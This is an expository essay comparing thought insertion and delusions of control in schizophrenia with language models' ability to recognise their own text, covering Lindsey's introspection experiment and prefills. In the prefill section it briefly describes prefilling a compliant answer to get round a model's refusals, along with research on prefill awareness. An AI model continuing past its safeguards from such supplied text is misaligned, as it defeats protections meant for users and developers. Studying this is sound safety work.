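# Thought Insertion, Passivity Experiences and the Sense of Agency over One's Own Words, in People and in Language Models

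## What it means to feel that an act, a thought or a text is one's own

The sense of agency is the sense of being the one who produces or controls an action or a thought. It accompanies nearly everything people do on purpose, so they hardly notice it. Much of what philosophers and neuroscientists know about it comes from people who lack it for some of their own thoughts or movements, including people with schizophrenia. In the last few years, researchers have studied the related question of whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can tell text they wrote from text that someone else wrote in their place.

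In *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher quotes a patient with schizophrenia who reported that thoughts such as "Kill God" came into their mind from outside. "It's just like my mind working, but it isn't," the patient said. According to the patient, the thoughts came from a man called Chris and were his.

A more ordinary experience is that of a patient whose arm is lifted by a doctor. The arm is the patient's, and the patient feels it rise, but the doctor is clearly the one lifting it.

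The third case involves a language model, which has no body. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) showed a sentence to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and asked for the word that came to mind. He inserted the unrelated word "bread" in place of the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model replied that the word was an accident.

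### Passivity experiences

Psychiatrists call it a passivity experience when a person's own thoughts, feelings or movements seem to them to be made or controlled by something else. The WHO fact sheet *Schizophrenia* (2025) lists "experiences of influence, control or passivity" as a symptom, along with persistent delusions, hallucinations, disorganised thinking and behaviour, and "negative" symptoms such as very limited speech and social withdrawal. Schizophrenia affects about 23 million people, or one in 345, and most often begins in late adolescence or the twenties.

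In thought insertion, a person reports that a thought in their mind is someone else's or that someone put it there. Other people report that someone takes their thoughts away, or that their thoughts spread to everyone around them. Still others report "made" impulses and acts, and some develop a delusion of control, the belief that an outside force produces their movements. Of these people, only those who report thought insertion regard the thought itself as someone else's. Humpston and Broome point out in *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion* that people who believe that others can hear their thoughts still regard the thoughts as their own, and so do people who feel that something makes them think.

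Most of these experiences are among the "first-rank symptoms", which psychiatrists traditionally considered characteristic of schizophrenia. That view is now disputed. Humpston and Broome accept that the symptoms are more common in schizophrenia and related disorders than elsewhere, but they do not treat them as proof of the diagnosis, and they cite work that found the symptoms had almost no clinical use. They also point out that the same patients still have plenty of thoughts and actions that feel entirely normal. Any explanation must therefore allow for the problem affecting only some thoughts and movements.

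### Agency and ownership

Gallagher starts from bodily movement. Somebody who reaches for a cup senses both that their body is moving and that they are the one moving it. The two senses normally occur together, but somebody who is shoved from behind and stumbles forward has only the first. They still sense that their own body is moving, but not that they started the movement.

The sense of ownership is the sense that a movement or thought is mine in that it occurs in my body or mind, whoever produces it. The stumbling person still has this sense but loses the sense of agency. Gallagher applies the distinction to thinking, where someone can have the sense of undergoing a thought without the sense of generating it. On this reading, the patient who heard from Chris still has ownership in this thin sense, because the thought occurs in the patient's mind and the patient says so. Humpston and Broome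 hold that ownership is lost too. Gallagher (2015) resists that view in *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion*, arguing that any richer notion of ownership depends on agency.

Philosophers' interest in this question predates the brain science. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that it makes no sense to ask someone who says "I think it is raining" whether they are sure that *they* are the one who thinks so. The person may be wrong about the rain, but apparently not about who is thinking it. John Campbell has proposed that thought insertion may be a counterexample, since the patient thinks a thought but denies being its thinker. Others dispute this, but his proposal meant that experiments might be relevant to what had been a remark about grammar.

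### Feeling it and judging it

Suppose a woman opens a window to cool a room. The fact of agency is that she opened it. The sense of agency is her experience of controlling the window and, through it, the temperature. If someone asks who let the cold in and she concludes that she did, that is a judgment of agency. The entry on the sense of agency in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the three because any one of them can be present without the others. For example, a court can find a defendant guilty even if the defendant sincerely felt no responsibility for what happened.

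People can fail to feel that they did something they did (a false negative), or feel that they did something they did not do (a false positive). People with psychosis show both errors. Some experience their own actions as the work of an outside influence, and a smaller number feel that their thoughts control events on which they have no effect. Healthy people also make such errors under some conditions. Gallagher describes experiments on people who cannot feel the position of an arm and have to rely on sight. When they see a video of somebody else's arm, they may say "I am moving my arm to the left."

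Asking people "Did you do that?" elicits a judgment rather than the feeling itself, and the question is usually odd because nobody else could have done it. Psychologists therefore looked for indirect signs of the feeling. In the best-known method, participants watch a rotating clock hand and press a key whenever they like, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. They then report where the hand stood at the press or at the tone. People place the press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the gap between them seems shorter than it was. This shortening disappears when the movement is passive, which is why researchers call the effect intentional binding and use it as an indirect measure of the feeling of agency. The measure is imperfect, since a meta-analysis found that a smaller binding effect still occurs when people only watch somebody else act, so some of the effect is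 unrelated to one's own agency.

A variation on the experiment suggests that the feeling comes from both prediction and reconstruction after the fact. The experimenters changed how often the tone followed the press. When it nearly always did, people perceived the press as later than it was even on the occasional trial with no tone, so the shift must have come from what they expected. When the tone was less reliable, the shift appeared only on trials in which it sounded, so the perception of the press depended on something that happened after it. The balance between prediction and reconstruction seems to depend on how good the prediction is.

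### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one of these words at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The program repeats this until the answer is complete.

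The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens.

Surprise measures how improbable a token was under the model. For a token with probability *p* it is −ln *p*, in units called nats, so "all" has a surprise of 0.82 nats and "that" has 2.53. Entropy is the average surprise over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*. It is 1.21 nats for the four words above and falls to 0.71 after "all", when "the" becomes the likely next word. Because the draw is random, a model sometimes writes a word to which it gave a low probability. This one would write "that" eight times in a hundred. A surprising word in the text is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that it came from elsewhere.

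Between reading the text and giving the probabilities, the network computes a large set of numbers, called activations, for each token. Training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that govern this computation, and as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a conversation does not change them. It changes only the text and the activations. A token carries no label showing whether the program drew it or a person typed it, and the same tokens in the same order produce the same activations either way. To tell the two apart, a model would have to rely on how well the text fits what the network would have predicted.

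The text does carry labels of another kind. A conversation with a chatbot reaches the network as one long document, in which special markers show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the developer's standing instructions, the user or the assistant, the character the model answers as. The markers give the speaker's role but don't guarantee who wrote the words that follow.

Language models are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in billions of tokens of other people's text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The model's predictions don't affect the text it is given next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, conclude that a model at this stage has no incentive to recognise its own output, since it never encounters any. Post-training turns this text predictor into an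 assistant, using examples of instructions and good responses, then pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and then problems with checkable answers. This training typically covers only the assistant's turns, which gives the assistant a special place among the characters the model could imitate. G. and Lindsey suggest that a post-trained model can benefit from recognising when it is the one writing.

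They use a distinction from machine learning for this. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do next, here the model's way of choosing the next token. Text that the model generated in the present context is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy, even if it appears in the assistant's turn. Much of post-training is off-policy, because the model often did not write the example responses that appear under its own role marker.

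### Prefills

Developers can write the beginning of the assistant's answer themselves and have the model continue from where it stops. They place this text, called a prefill, in the model's turn as if the model had produced it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of instructions for users of earlier Claude models, recommends prefilling to skip preambles, force an answer into a fixed format and keep a character consistent in role-play. One of Jurafsky and Martin's sample prompts asks whether a review is positive or negative and then opens the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is" and an open bracket, so that the model is almost bound to continue with the letter of one of the two choices.

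People also use prefills to get round a model's refusals, by starting a compliant answer that the model would not have started itself. Safety researchers use them to see how a model continues from bad behaviour, so it matters to them whether the model treats the words as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) defines prefill awareness as the ability to tell supplied or altered text from the model's own output. The paper measures what a model says about the text separately from whether the model goes along with it.

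### Sorting what one produced from what one received

Two kinds of evidence could help a person or a model tell what it produced from what it received. The first comes from before the event. A person who moves an arm has issued a command, and many neuroscientists think that a comparator in the brain checks the result against a prediction made from that command. The second comes afterwards, when the person considers whether the result looks like something they would have done. Lindsey describes a similar pair of possibilities for a model faced with a word such as "bread". The model might work out afresh, from the text alone, what it would have said, or it might draw on activations from before the word appeared, in which the network had already prepared an answer.

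The opening cases are less alike than they look, because only some of the denials were correct. Claude was right to disown "bread", and so is anyone who says the doctor moved their arm. The patient who heard from Chris was, as far as anyone else can tell, producing the thoughts while denying it. A model would make the patient's mistake if it disowned text it had generated. A model that accepts a stranger's words as its own makes the opposite mistake, as does the person who takes the wrong arm on video for their own.

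When the subject is a model, "accepting" and "disowning" refer only to its reports and behavior. People can be asked for a judgment, and timing tasks with a clock and a tone give some indirect evidence of the feeling behind it. Nobody has a comparable measure of feeling in a language model. Even its reports need careful interpretation, because its training text is full of people describing their own minds, and it can produce similar descriptions without drawing on any information about its internal state. Lindsey designed experiments to rule that out in a few narrow cases, but does not try to settle whether AI systems have subjective experience. A model may correctly disown a word, and do so on the basis of its internal state, but whether it felt anything in doing so would still be an open question.

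## Thought insertion: what patients report and what is missing from the experience

In a 1992 book, the neuropsychologist Chris Frith described a patient who said that thoughts came from "this chap, Chris." Almost everyone who writes about thought insertion repeats that report, usually next to one the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor published in 1970. Mellor's patient described looking out of a window and thinking that the garden looked nice and the grass looked cool. Then, the patient said, the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, came in and crowded out everything else. "He treats my mind like a screen and flashes his thoughts on to it," the patient said.

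Philosophers have relied heavily on these two quotations. Henriksen, Parnas and Zahavi (2019), in *Thought insertion and disturbed for-me-ness (minimal selfhood) in schizophrenia*, complain that many authors explain the symptom from a couple of recycled examples without ever getting a clinical grasp of it. Mellor's quotation contains no example of an inserted thought, because the remarks about the garden and the grass are the patient's own, and the patient never reveals what Andrews was thinking. López-Silva (2024), in *Making sense of the doxastic approach to thought insertion*, nevertheless cites the garden and the grass as thoughts that Andrews put there.

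Less famous reports differ from these two in many ways. Some patients do not feel anything enter their minds. Henriksen and colleagues describe a man who at first denied that alien thoughts were being inserted into his head. When questioned further, he said that he did have thoughts that were not his own. He had probably said no because, for him, they were simply there. One of their own patients had thoughts about death that were not hers, but she could not work out whose they were. Mellor's patient had no other thoughts at the time, which is also rare. Most patients can tell the alien thoughts from their own.

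Patients who do identify a source name many different ones. Elyn Saks, who wrote a memoir of her psychosis, knew "instinctively" that some houses had put certain ideas in her head and that the ideas belonged to them. A patient of the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers reported receiving, by electricity, the thought of murdering someone called Lissi. Around 1800, James Tilly Matthews blamed machines called air-looms, which he believed could make or steal ideas. *Dream Insertion* (Clayton and Grover, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man with schizophrenia who believed that an outside agent was inserting his dreams.

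*I Me Mine* reproduces another report, from an earlier collection, that is especially useful for testing theories. A woman said that her own thoughts might say the same thing as the alien ones, "but the feeling isn't the same". The content of the alien thoughts therefore does not alone explain why they seemed to be someone else's.

### Definition, frequency and neighbouring symptoms

In *Re-examining thought insertion* (2003), Mullins and Spence reviewed 36 papers and 14 books and found that clinicians identify the symptom reliably if they use the narrow definition, in which the patient takes the thought itself to be someone else's.

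Clinical definitions still differ on whether thought insertion is a belief or an experience, as Langland-Hassan points out in *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion*. One common rating scale requires the patient to *believe* that thoughts have entered from outside, while the Present State Examination, a standard psychiatric interview, requires the patient to *experience* this. Someone could therefore meet the first definition without any odd experience, or the second without any delusion. This matters because most philosophers in the debate try to describe an experience, and there may not be a single experience to describe.

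Mellor found thought insertion in 19.7 per cent of patients with schizophrenia. A 1999 study by Peralta and Cuesta found it in 19 per cent, but also in 7.2 per cent of people with mood disorders, 8 per cent of those with brief reactive psychoses and 6 per cent of those with atypical psychoses, so it is not specific to schizophrenia. Researchers have studied it little, given how common it is among people with schizophrenia. Mullins and Spence found no study of what goes wrong in the brain in thought insertion specifically, and no systematic study of what the experience is like.

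Mullins and Spence distinguish thought insertion from related symptoms by asking who does the thinking, who owns the resulting thought, and whether anything seems to cross the boundary of the mind.

| Symptom | Who is in control, according to the patient | Whose thought it is | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought insertion | Someone else | Someone else's | A thought comes in |
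| Influenced thinking | Someone else | The patient's | An influence comes in |
| Thought withdrawal | Someone else | The patient's | A thought goes out |
| Obsessional thinking | The patient | The patient's | Nothing |

Influenced thinking is more common than insertion. Peralta and Cuesta found it in 35.8 per cent of people with schizophrenia. One man told Spence and his colleagues that "great forces" were at work against his thinking but that his thoughts were still his own. These distinctions are subtle, and Mullins and Spence warn that clinicians may draw them differently.

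The boundary between thought insertion and hearing voices is less clear. Clinicians typically describe audible voices as hallucinations and soundless ones as thought insertion. According to *From Computation to the First-Person*, this division may be too precise for an experience that is itself ambiguous.

### Can anyone be wrong about whose thought it is?

In 1968 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker turned Wittgenstein's point, that people cannot sensibly doubt who is thinking their own thoughts, into a general principle.

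Suppose two people fall over in a tangle of limbs, and one of them sees a bleeding hand and says "I'm bleeding". If the hand is the other person's, the speaker is right that somebody is bleeding but wrong about who. Somebody who says "I have a headache" because their head hurts cannot make that mistake, since they did not first notice a headache and then work out whose it was. Philosophers call judgments like the one about the headache immune to error through misidentification. Gareth Evans argued that some knowledge of one's own body is also immune. A woman who feels, without looking, that her legs are crossed does not have to identify the legs as hers.

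Strictly speaking, the patients' reports are consistent with this principle. It concerns judgments such as "I am thinking this", but the patient judges "Chris is thinking this". A counterexample would be someone who judges a thought to be their own on the basis of introspection and is wrong because it is somebody else's. The reports do, however, weaken the reason for believing the principle, which was that introspection leaves no further question about whose thought it is. The patient seems to be aware of the thought, to ask whose it is, and to get the answer wrong.

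Campbell accepts this result. On his view, a thought seems fully mine only if I am aware of it by introspection and it seems to come from my long-standing beliefs and desires, and in thought insertion the second condition fails. Annalisa Coliva instead thinks the link between introspecting a thought and its being one's own is so basic that the patient's words, taken literally, make no sense. Billon (2011), in *Does consciousness entail subjectivity?*, replies that mental illness does not make a person's words meaningless. Some of these patients reason perfectly well, and the symptom is puzzling only because they seem to mean what they say.

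### Ownership without agency

Lynn Stephens and George Graham proposed an account that keeps the principle and still treats the patient as sensible. Like Gallagher, they hold that the patient has lost the sense of agency over the thought but kept the sense of ownership.

Frith's patient says that a thought is in their own mind but is Chris's, which seems contradictory. People normally regard their thoughts as things they do, not just as things that happen to them, so Stephens and Graham conclude that the patient is denying having done the thinking.

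On this reading, the patient is right about whose mind the thought is in and wrong only about who produced it, so the report does not contradict Shoemaker's principle. This reading also distinguishes insertion from influence, in which the patient believes only that somebody *caused* them to think the thought.

Stephens and Graham also explain why someone would stop regarding a thought as their own doing. In their example, a young mother called Mary finds the words "Bad mother" running through her head. She sees herself as caring and competent, and does not recognise in herself the attitudes the words would naturally express, so she may get a strong impression that someone else is speaking to her.

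Gallagher thinks that Stephens and Graham place the failure too late, in the patient's reflections on the thought. He holds that the sense of agency is part of the experience of thinking itself, before any reflection. In his view, Frith's patient felt no agency over the thought "Kill God" and reported this accurately, rather than examining the thought and inferring that someone else must have had it. Gallagher suggests that ordinary thoughts come with a slight anticipation of what comes next, which he calls "protention", a term borrowed from Edmund Husserl, and that inserted thoughts lack this anticipation.

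### Tunes in the head

Most people have had a tune stuck in their head. It comes uninvited and continues despite efforts to stop it, but nobody concludes that someone else is producing it. *Thought Insertion Clarified* (Ratcliffe and Wilkinson, 2015) gives another example, a stray thought about punching someone on the nose to see how they would react. The thought may surprise the person who has it, but they still experience it as their own. If lacking the feeling of producing a thought were enough to make it seem someone else's, thought insertion would be an everyday experience.

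Obsessive-compulsive disorder is a harder case for the agency account, because the loss of control is much greater. Billon describes these patients as constantly fighting off unpleasant thoughts, an effort that makes the thoughts come back more often. They can feel completely passive and still say that the thoughts are theirs. Mullins and Spence class obsessional thinking as the patient's own doing, but this doesn't show that patients feel in control. Their table records whom the patient regards as the thinker, and a patient can accept that role without feeling any control.

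So a missing feeling of agency is not enough to produce thought insertion. It could still contribute, and defenders of the agency account have tried to identify what else is needed.

Stephens and Graham suggest that patients disown inserted thoughts because the thoughts clash with their picture of themselves, whereas obsessional thoughts fit that picture. Billon thinks the clinical evidence counts against this. A loving parent who has an obsessional thought of harming their child is horrified because they regard the thought as their own and fear what it reveals. About 90 per cent of people have unwanted thoughts with similar content and easily dismiss them. Patients who recover from obsessive-compulsive disorder still have the thoughts and regard them as their own, but no longer believe that they reveal anything. In all these cases, people own thoughts that clash with how they see themselves.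 The woman whose own thoughts "might say the same thing" presents the opposite problem, since she disowned thoughts that she could apparently have had herself.

Gallagher answers that even an unbidden thought is anticipated to some degree, though the anticipation may be completely indeterminate. Billon sees no reason to accept this unless one has already decided that only inserted thoughts can be wholly unexpected. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson also cite a survey in which 38 per cent of people who heard voices said they could bring one on. If inserted thoughts are at all like voices, a thought can be expected and still seem alien, which is a further difficulty for Gallagher's view.

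*Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* summarises Johannes Roessler's proposal that people normally know their thoughts by following a train of thought as they think it. An inserted thought does not make sense as part of any such train. Neither does a tune that comes to mind while someone is doing their tax return, so this proposal also needs something more to distinguish inserted thoughts from ordinary interruptions.

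*Delusions of Thought Insertion and the Sense of Agency* makes a more promising suggestion, that patients with thought insertion have lost the capacity to try to suppress a thought. Most people are bad at getting rid of a tune stuck in their head, but they can at least recognize that they do not want to think it and try to suppress it. Losing this capacity would distinguish these patients from people with obsessions, who constantly try to suppress their thoughts and fail. Jaspers's remark that patients do not oppose their inserted thoughts in any way fits this suggestion. But Mullins and Spence mention a man who screamed to stop thoughts from entering his mind, and it is hard to see that as anything other than trying to suppress them.

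Pedrini (2016), in *Rescuing the 'Loss-of-Agency' Account of Thought Insertion*, gives up the idea that people normally feel they produce their thoughts on purpose. She instead ties agency to how a thought disposes a person to understand what acting on it would be, and to treat it as a reason. On her account, only an agent can have thoughts with these dispositions, which give ordinary thinkers a sense of being involved in their own thinking, whether or not they called the thought up. This works well for beliefs and desires, but less well for a tune stuck in someone's head, which gives them no reason to do anything and still seems to be theirs.

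Clayton and Grover's patient, who disowned his dreams, makes the problem harder. People rarely feel that they are producing their dreams, so he had no ordinary sense of agency over them to lose. A single case cannot settle much, and he may have come to believe the dreams were not his without any change in what dreaming was like for him. But the case suggests that patients can disown kinds of mental events that never felt like their own doing.

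One remaining option is that the difference lies in processes nobody is aware of. Frith took this view when he proposed that the brain predicts its own thoughts much as it predicts movements. A tune and an inserted thought could then both lack any feeling of effort but differ in how the brain handled them.

### Whether ownership goes too

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti and the psychiatrist Matthew Broome saw the problem of unbidden thoughts as a reason to look beyond agency when explaining thought insertion. They also doubted that anybody really owns a thought from which they feel so "radically alienated".

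For Bortolotti and Broome, to own a thought, a person must be ready to ascribe it to themselves as well as have it occur in their mind. To be its author, the person must be able to endorse it, which means standing behind its content and giving reasons for it. Frith's patient does not count "Kill God" among their own thoughts or stand behind it, so Bortolotti and Broome conclude that ownership and authorship are both missing. The tune in the head still counts as owned on their account, because the person readily ascribes it to themselves even though they did not call it up.

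The parent with the obsessional thought of harming their child rejects the thought completely but still ascribes it to themselves, so failing to endorse a thought is not sufficient for thought insertion. The difference between this parent and the patient with thought insertion must then be the failure to ascribe, which comes close to restating what needs explaining. Bortolotti and Broome can fairly answer that their first aim was to describe the symptom correctly, and that a theory of its causes is of little use if it explains the wrong thing.

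*Authorship and control over thoughts* (2015) raises a different objection. In ordinary conversation, a listener who understands what a friend says has the thought in mind, and may fully endorse it, without being its author. The paper proposes instead that people judge authorship by combining many clues, including the social situation, and that there is no basic feeling of authorship for a patient to lose.

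Maiese (2015), in *Thought insertion as a disownership symptom*, also holds that ownership is lost, but explains the loss through feelings rather than endorsement. She argues that a patient can remain the subject of a thought, the one in whose mind it occurs, while losing the sense that it is theirs. On her account, feelings normally supply that sense by framing a situation and giving each sensation and thought its significance for the person, and this framing weakens in schizophrenia. "Kill God" would then occur to Frith's patient without the emotional connection that ties other thoughts to the patient's life.

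Gallagher's reply, that any richer ownership depends on agency, applies to this view too. Maiese's best evidence against him is that patients with schizophrenia also report that their own bodies feel alien. A lost sense of agency can hardly explain this, because people do not normally produce the sensations in their legs. However, her account has trouble explaining why patients usually disown only some thoughts and can say which, since a general weakening of feeling should affect most of what they think.

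### Taking patients at their word

Patients say that the thought is not theirs. Stephens and Graham, Gallagher, and Campbell all take this to mean "this thought is mine but I didn't produce it". Billon objects that patients don't say this, and asks why anyone would say a thought is not theirs to mean that it is theirs in one sense but not in another.

His own argument runs as follows.

1. People can tell, simply by introspecting, whether a thought they are having feels like theirs.
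2. There is no independent evidence that these patients are much worse at this than other people.
3. So when a patient says that a thought is not theirs, it does not feel like theirs.
4. A fully conscious thought always feels like one's own.
5. So an inserted thought is not fully conscious, even though the patient is aware of it.

This odd-sounding conclusion depends on a distinction between being aware of a thought and there being something it is like to think it. Billon compares seeing a red apple with looking at a picture of one. In both cases the person is aware of an apple, but the picture is an object they inspect, not one of their experiences. For Frith's patient, "Kill God" is like the picture. The patient comes across the sentence in their own head and, since a thought needs a thinker, naturally supposes that it is somebody else's. Billon notes that patients often make similar comparisons,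 likening these thoughts to pictures on a screen or pieces of information.

Something can be "in me" simply in the sense that it is always easy to notice and goes wherever I go. Tinnitus is in a person's head in that sense, and nobody regards the ringing as one of their thoughts. So being in my mind may not be enough to make a thought mine, though Billon thinks his opponents rely on the idea that such a thought is mine by definition.

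*Agency and Anxiety* argues that the problem could still be one of agency even if all of this is true. If a patient comes across a thought as they would a sentence on a page, it seems to them that their own thinking did not generate it, which is to say that they lack a sense of agency for it. Billon replies that the disturbance of ownership explains the disturbance of agency, because in his view the sense of agency is just the sense of owning the intention behind an act. A disturbance of ownership could therefore produce all the disturbances of agency that psychologists have found, while a disturbance of agency alone would not distinguish insertion from obsession.

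Henriksen and colleagues dispute the second and third steps. One of their examples is a woman who was hallucinating but firmly and sincerely denied hearing voices, because she was convinced that she was hearing real people on the other side of the globe. Her case shows that patients may not mean what a clinician or philosopher takes their words to mean. A patient who says a thought is "not mine" may not mean that it lacks the sense of ownership as any theory defines it. Patients also often begin by saying that it is *as if* a thought belonged to someone else, and only later drop the "as if".

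This objection works against treating a single sentence as data, as most of the debate has done, but it does not show that Billon's reading is wrong. Billon and his critics agree that his hypothesis would benefit from confirmation in controlled interviews.

### Whether experience loses its first-person character

Some philosophers trust the reports, as Billon does, but reject his fourth step. Thomas Metzinger and Timothy Lane hold that a patient can have a conscious thought without experiencing it as their own. Lane distinguishes hosting a thought from owning it, and on his view Frith's patient only hosts the thought "Kill God". If he is right, consciousness does not have to involve any sense of self.

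Henriksen and colleagues defend the contrary view, that every experience has "for-me-ness", meaning that it is present to the person who has it in a way it is present to nobody else. A dentist may know a great deal about a patient's toothache, but only the patient feels it. Similarly, however foreign "Kill God" seems, the patient finds it in their own mind and not in Chris's, which is why it is so disturbing. The thought therefore keeps its first-person character, and thought insertion is not a counterexample.

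They think this character is damaged. Patients often describe a growing distance from their own minds long before they become psychotic. One man saw his thoughts as images or subtitles through a spot of light inside his head, as if watching television from two metres away. Another person described two selves, an outer one that watched and gave orders and an inner one that spoke. Henriksen and colleagues see thought insertion as the end of such a process. First the patient feels removed from their thoughts. Then some thoughts seem not to come from the patient. The patient becomes convinced that these thoughts are not their own and finally attributes them to someone or something else.

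This puts the inserted thought at the end of a long history, whereas the agency account treats it as an isolated fault. A tune stuck in the head has no such history, which may be why nobody disowns it.

*The future of phenomenological psychopathology*, a 2024 overview, describes an objection by Feyaerts, Nelson and Sass to the view that for-me-ness is both universal and disturbed. They argue that if a minimal sense of self is present in all consciousness, it cannot also be what distinguishes schizophrenia. Henriksen and colleagues reply that disturbed for-me-ness is still for-me-ness, just as the water in a glass is still there after red syrup has coloured all of it.

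The reply is only partly convincing. Their argument that inserted thoughts keep their first-person character relies on nobody else having access to those thoughts, and this privacy does not seem to come in degrees. The quality that fades in their examples is closer to what William James called the "warmth and intimacy" of one's own thoughts, which a thought could lose entirely and still be private. It is also doubtful whether anyone can observe the basic feeling in question. According to *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance*, the supposed sense of "mineness" comes before reflection and is therefore difficult to reach by reflecting, which is a problem for such theories.

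### Between thinking and perceiving

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson think that others in the debate have misidentified what seems alien. A patient who attributes the thought "Kill God" to Chris might experience Chris's *act of thinking* as happening in their own mind, or might experience only *what Chris thinks* as appearing there. The famous quotations fit either reading, but Ratcliffe and Wilkinson argue for the second.

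Ratcliffe and Wilkinson draw their evidence from people who hear voices that make little or no sound. They and their colleagues ran an internet questionnaire in 2013, and the respondents they quote had a range of psychiatric diagnoses. Several described the same experience both as a voice and as a thought. One wrote that the voices inside their head were "like thoughts, only they are not my own". Another placed the experience "at some kind of border between thinking and hearing", and others compared it to telepathy. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson infer that soundless voices and inserted thoughts are often the same experience described in two ways. The content is the kind people think, but it seems to come from elsewhere, as things do in perception.

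If so, they argue, appealing to ownership and agency does not help. When a man looks at a chair, the experience is his, but that does not make the chair part of his mind. Frith's patient likewise owns an experience of "Kill God" coming from outside, and saying that the patient still owns the thought adds nothing to this. Agency does not distinguish thinking from perceiving either, since people look and listen actively, while tunes and stray thoughts come without effort. A theory of thought insertion needs to explain why the patient's experience is no longer clearly one of thinking or one of perceiving.

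A defender of Gallagher could answer that "experienced as coming from elsewhere" is just another name for a missing sense of agency. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson would point to the tune again. It comes without any feeling of agency, but it does not seem to come from elsewhere in the way a voice does, so the two must differ in some way that the word "agency" does not cover. That seems right, but Ratcliffe and Wilkinson still have to say what the difference is.

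Their tentative answer is anxiety. Thoughts often take a moment to form. Someone at an airport may first sense that something is wrong, then that they have forgotten something, and only then that it is their passport. A person can therefore begin to dread a thought while it is still forming. Because people are usually anxious about things that confront them, the dreaded thought comes to seem like something outside the self, like an abusive letter one cannot stop reading. This would explain why voices so often consist of insults, which a random fault in some mechanism would not.

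But people with obsessions also dread their thoughts, and they do not disown them. Ordinary cases of thought insertion do not all look frightening, either. Henriksen and colleagues mention trivial, emotionally neutral thoughts that break into a patient's thinking before psychosis begins. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson offer the account for only some cases, so the neutral thoughts do not refute it, but the comparison with obsessions still counts against it.

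### Whether there is one experience to explain

All these positions assume that patients believe something strange because they have experienced something strange. López-Silva asks how much of the belief is already in the experience. Frith's patient may have experienced "Kill God" as a thought that came from Chris, and simply believed the experience. Or the patient may have had a vaguer experience, such as a thought that felt peculiar, and explained it by attributing the thought to Chris.

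The first possibility would explain why patients are so certain from the start. Saks did not seem to reason her way to the belief that the thoughts came from the houses. The second fits the woman who knew that the thoughts about death were not hers but never found out who gave them to her. López-Silva thinks the answer may lie between the two. He also warns against separating thoughts from perceptions too sharply in psychosis, where patients describe thoughts with a colour or a weight, and one could point to where they entered his head.

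Langland-Hassan doubts that there is an experience peculiar to thought insertion. He once defended an account based on a failure to monitor inner speech, and still considers it promising, but he now suggests that thought insertion is a persecutory delusion, a belief that others intend to harm the patient. More than 70 per cent of people with a first episode of psychosis have such delusions. Some believe that the secret service is following them, and nobody looks for an experience shared by all of these people and no one else. On this view, Frith's patient has formed an irrational belief about what Chris is doing to them, and "Kill God" may have felt no different from any other unwelcome thought.

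This account avoids the problem of the tune, because it doesn't require inserted thoughts to lack something that a tune has. But it implies that patients who say their inserted thoughts *feel* different are either mistaken or describing something that other patients do not share. It also fits badly with patients who do not suspect anyone, or who welcome the thoughts. Henriksen and colleagues describe a patient who believed that God was sending him "solemn thoughts".

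Langland-Hassan points to evidence that could help decide between explanations of thought insertion. Clinicians do not currently ask patients whether their inserted thoughts come in a particular language, such as English. If the thoughts do, the brain's speech-production system is probably involved, which makes an account based on inner speech more plausible. If thought insertion is a persecutory delusion, treatments that work for other persecutory delusions should also work for it.

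## Delusions of control: how the brain may recognise its own movements

"My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them," one of Mellor's patients reported. The patient felt no connection with what the fingers did. Blakemore (2003) introduces delusions of control with this report in *Touching on the cause of delusions* and points out that the actions can be as ordinary as picking up a cup or combing one's hair.

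Patients usually intend the movements they disown. This patient may well have wanted to write something, and the hand did what was needed, but they did not feel that they were moving it. They had lost the sense of agency but kept the sense of ownership, since they still said "my fingers". Such cases are easier to investigate than inserted thoughts, because an experimenter can record what a hand did and change what its owner sees or feels.

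### From a goal to an error signal

The leading explanation began with a puzzle about vision. Whenever the eyes move, the image on the retina shifts, yet the room seems to stay still. Pressing gently on the side of one eye, however, makes the room appear to move. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict the shift and then discounts it. Pressing on the eye moves it without such a command, so the brain does not predict the shift or discount it.

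Christensen and Grünbaum's *Sense of Agency for Movements* (2018) traces how this idea spread from eye movements to psychiatry. In 1978, Irwin Feinberg suggested that people with schizophrenia may have trouble distinguishing movements they produce from those with an outside cause. Frith developed this suggestion into a theory of several symptoms, including inserted thoughts and voices. By about 2000, the theory had roughly the following form, illustrated here with someone reaching for a pen.

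1. The person has a goal, which is to have their hand on the pen.
2. The motor system works out a command to the muscles that should get the hand there.
3. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to a forward model, a system in the brain that has learned what such commands usually lead to.
4. The forward model predicts where the hand will go and what the person will see and feel. Corollary discharge carries this expectation to the sensory areas.
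5. The hand moves, and the eyes, skin and joints send back the actual feedback.
6. The comparator subtracts the prediction from the feedback. If almost nothing is left over, the movement registers as the person's own. A large error suggests an outside cause, such as somebody pushing the arm.

The motor system can also use the prediction before any feedback arrives, comparing the predicted position with the intended one to correct a reach that is about to miss. These corrections are so fast and automatic that people in one experiment had trouble holding them back when told to.

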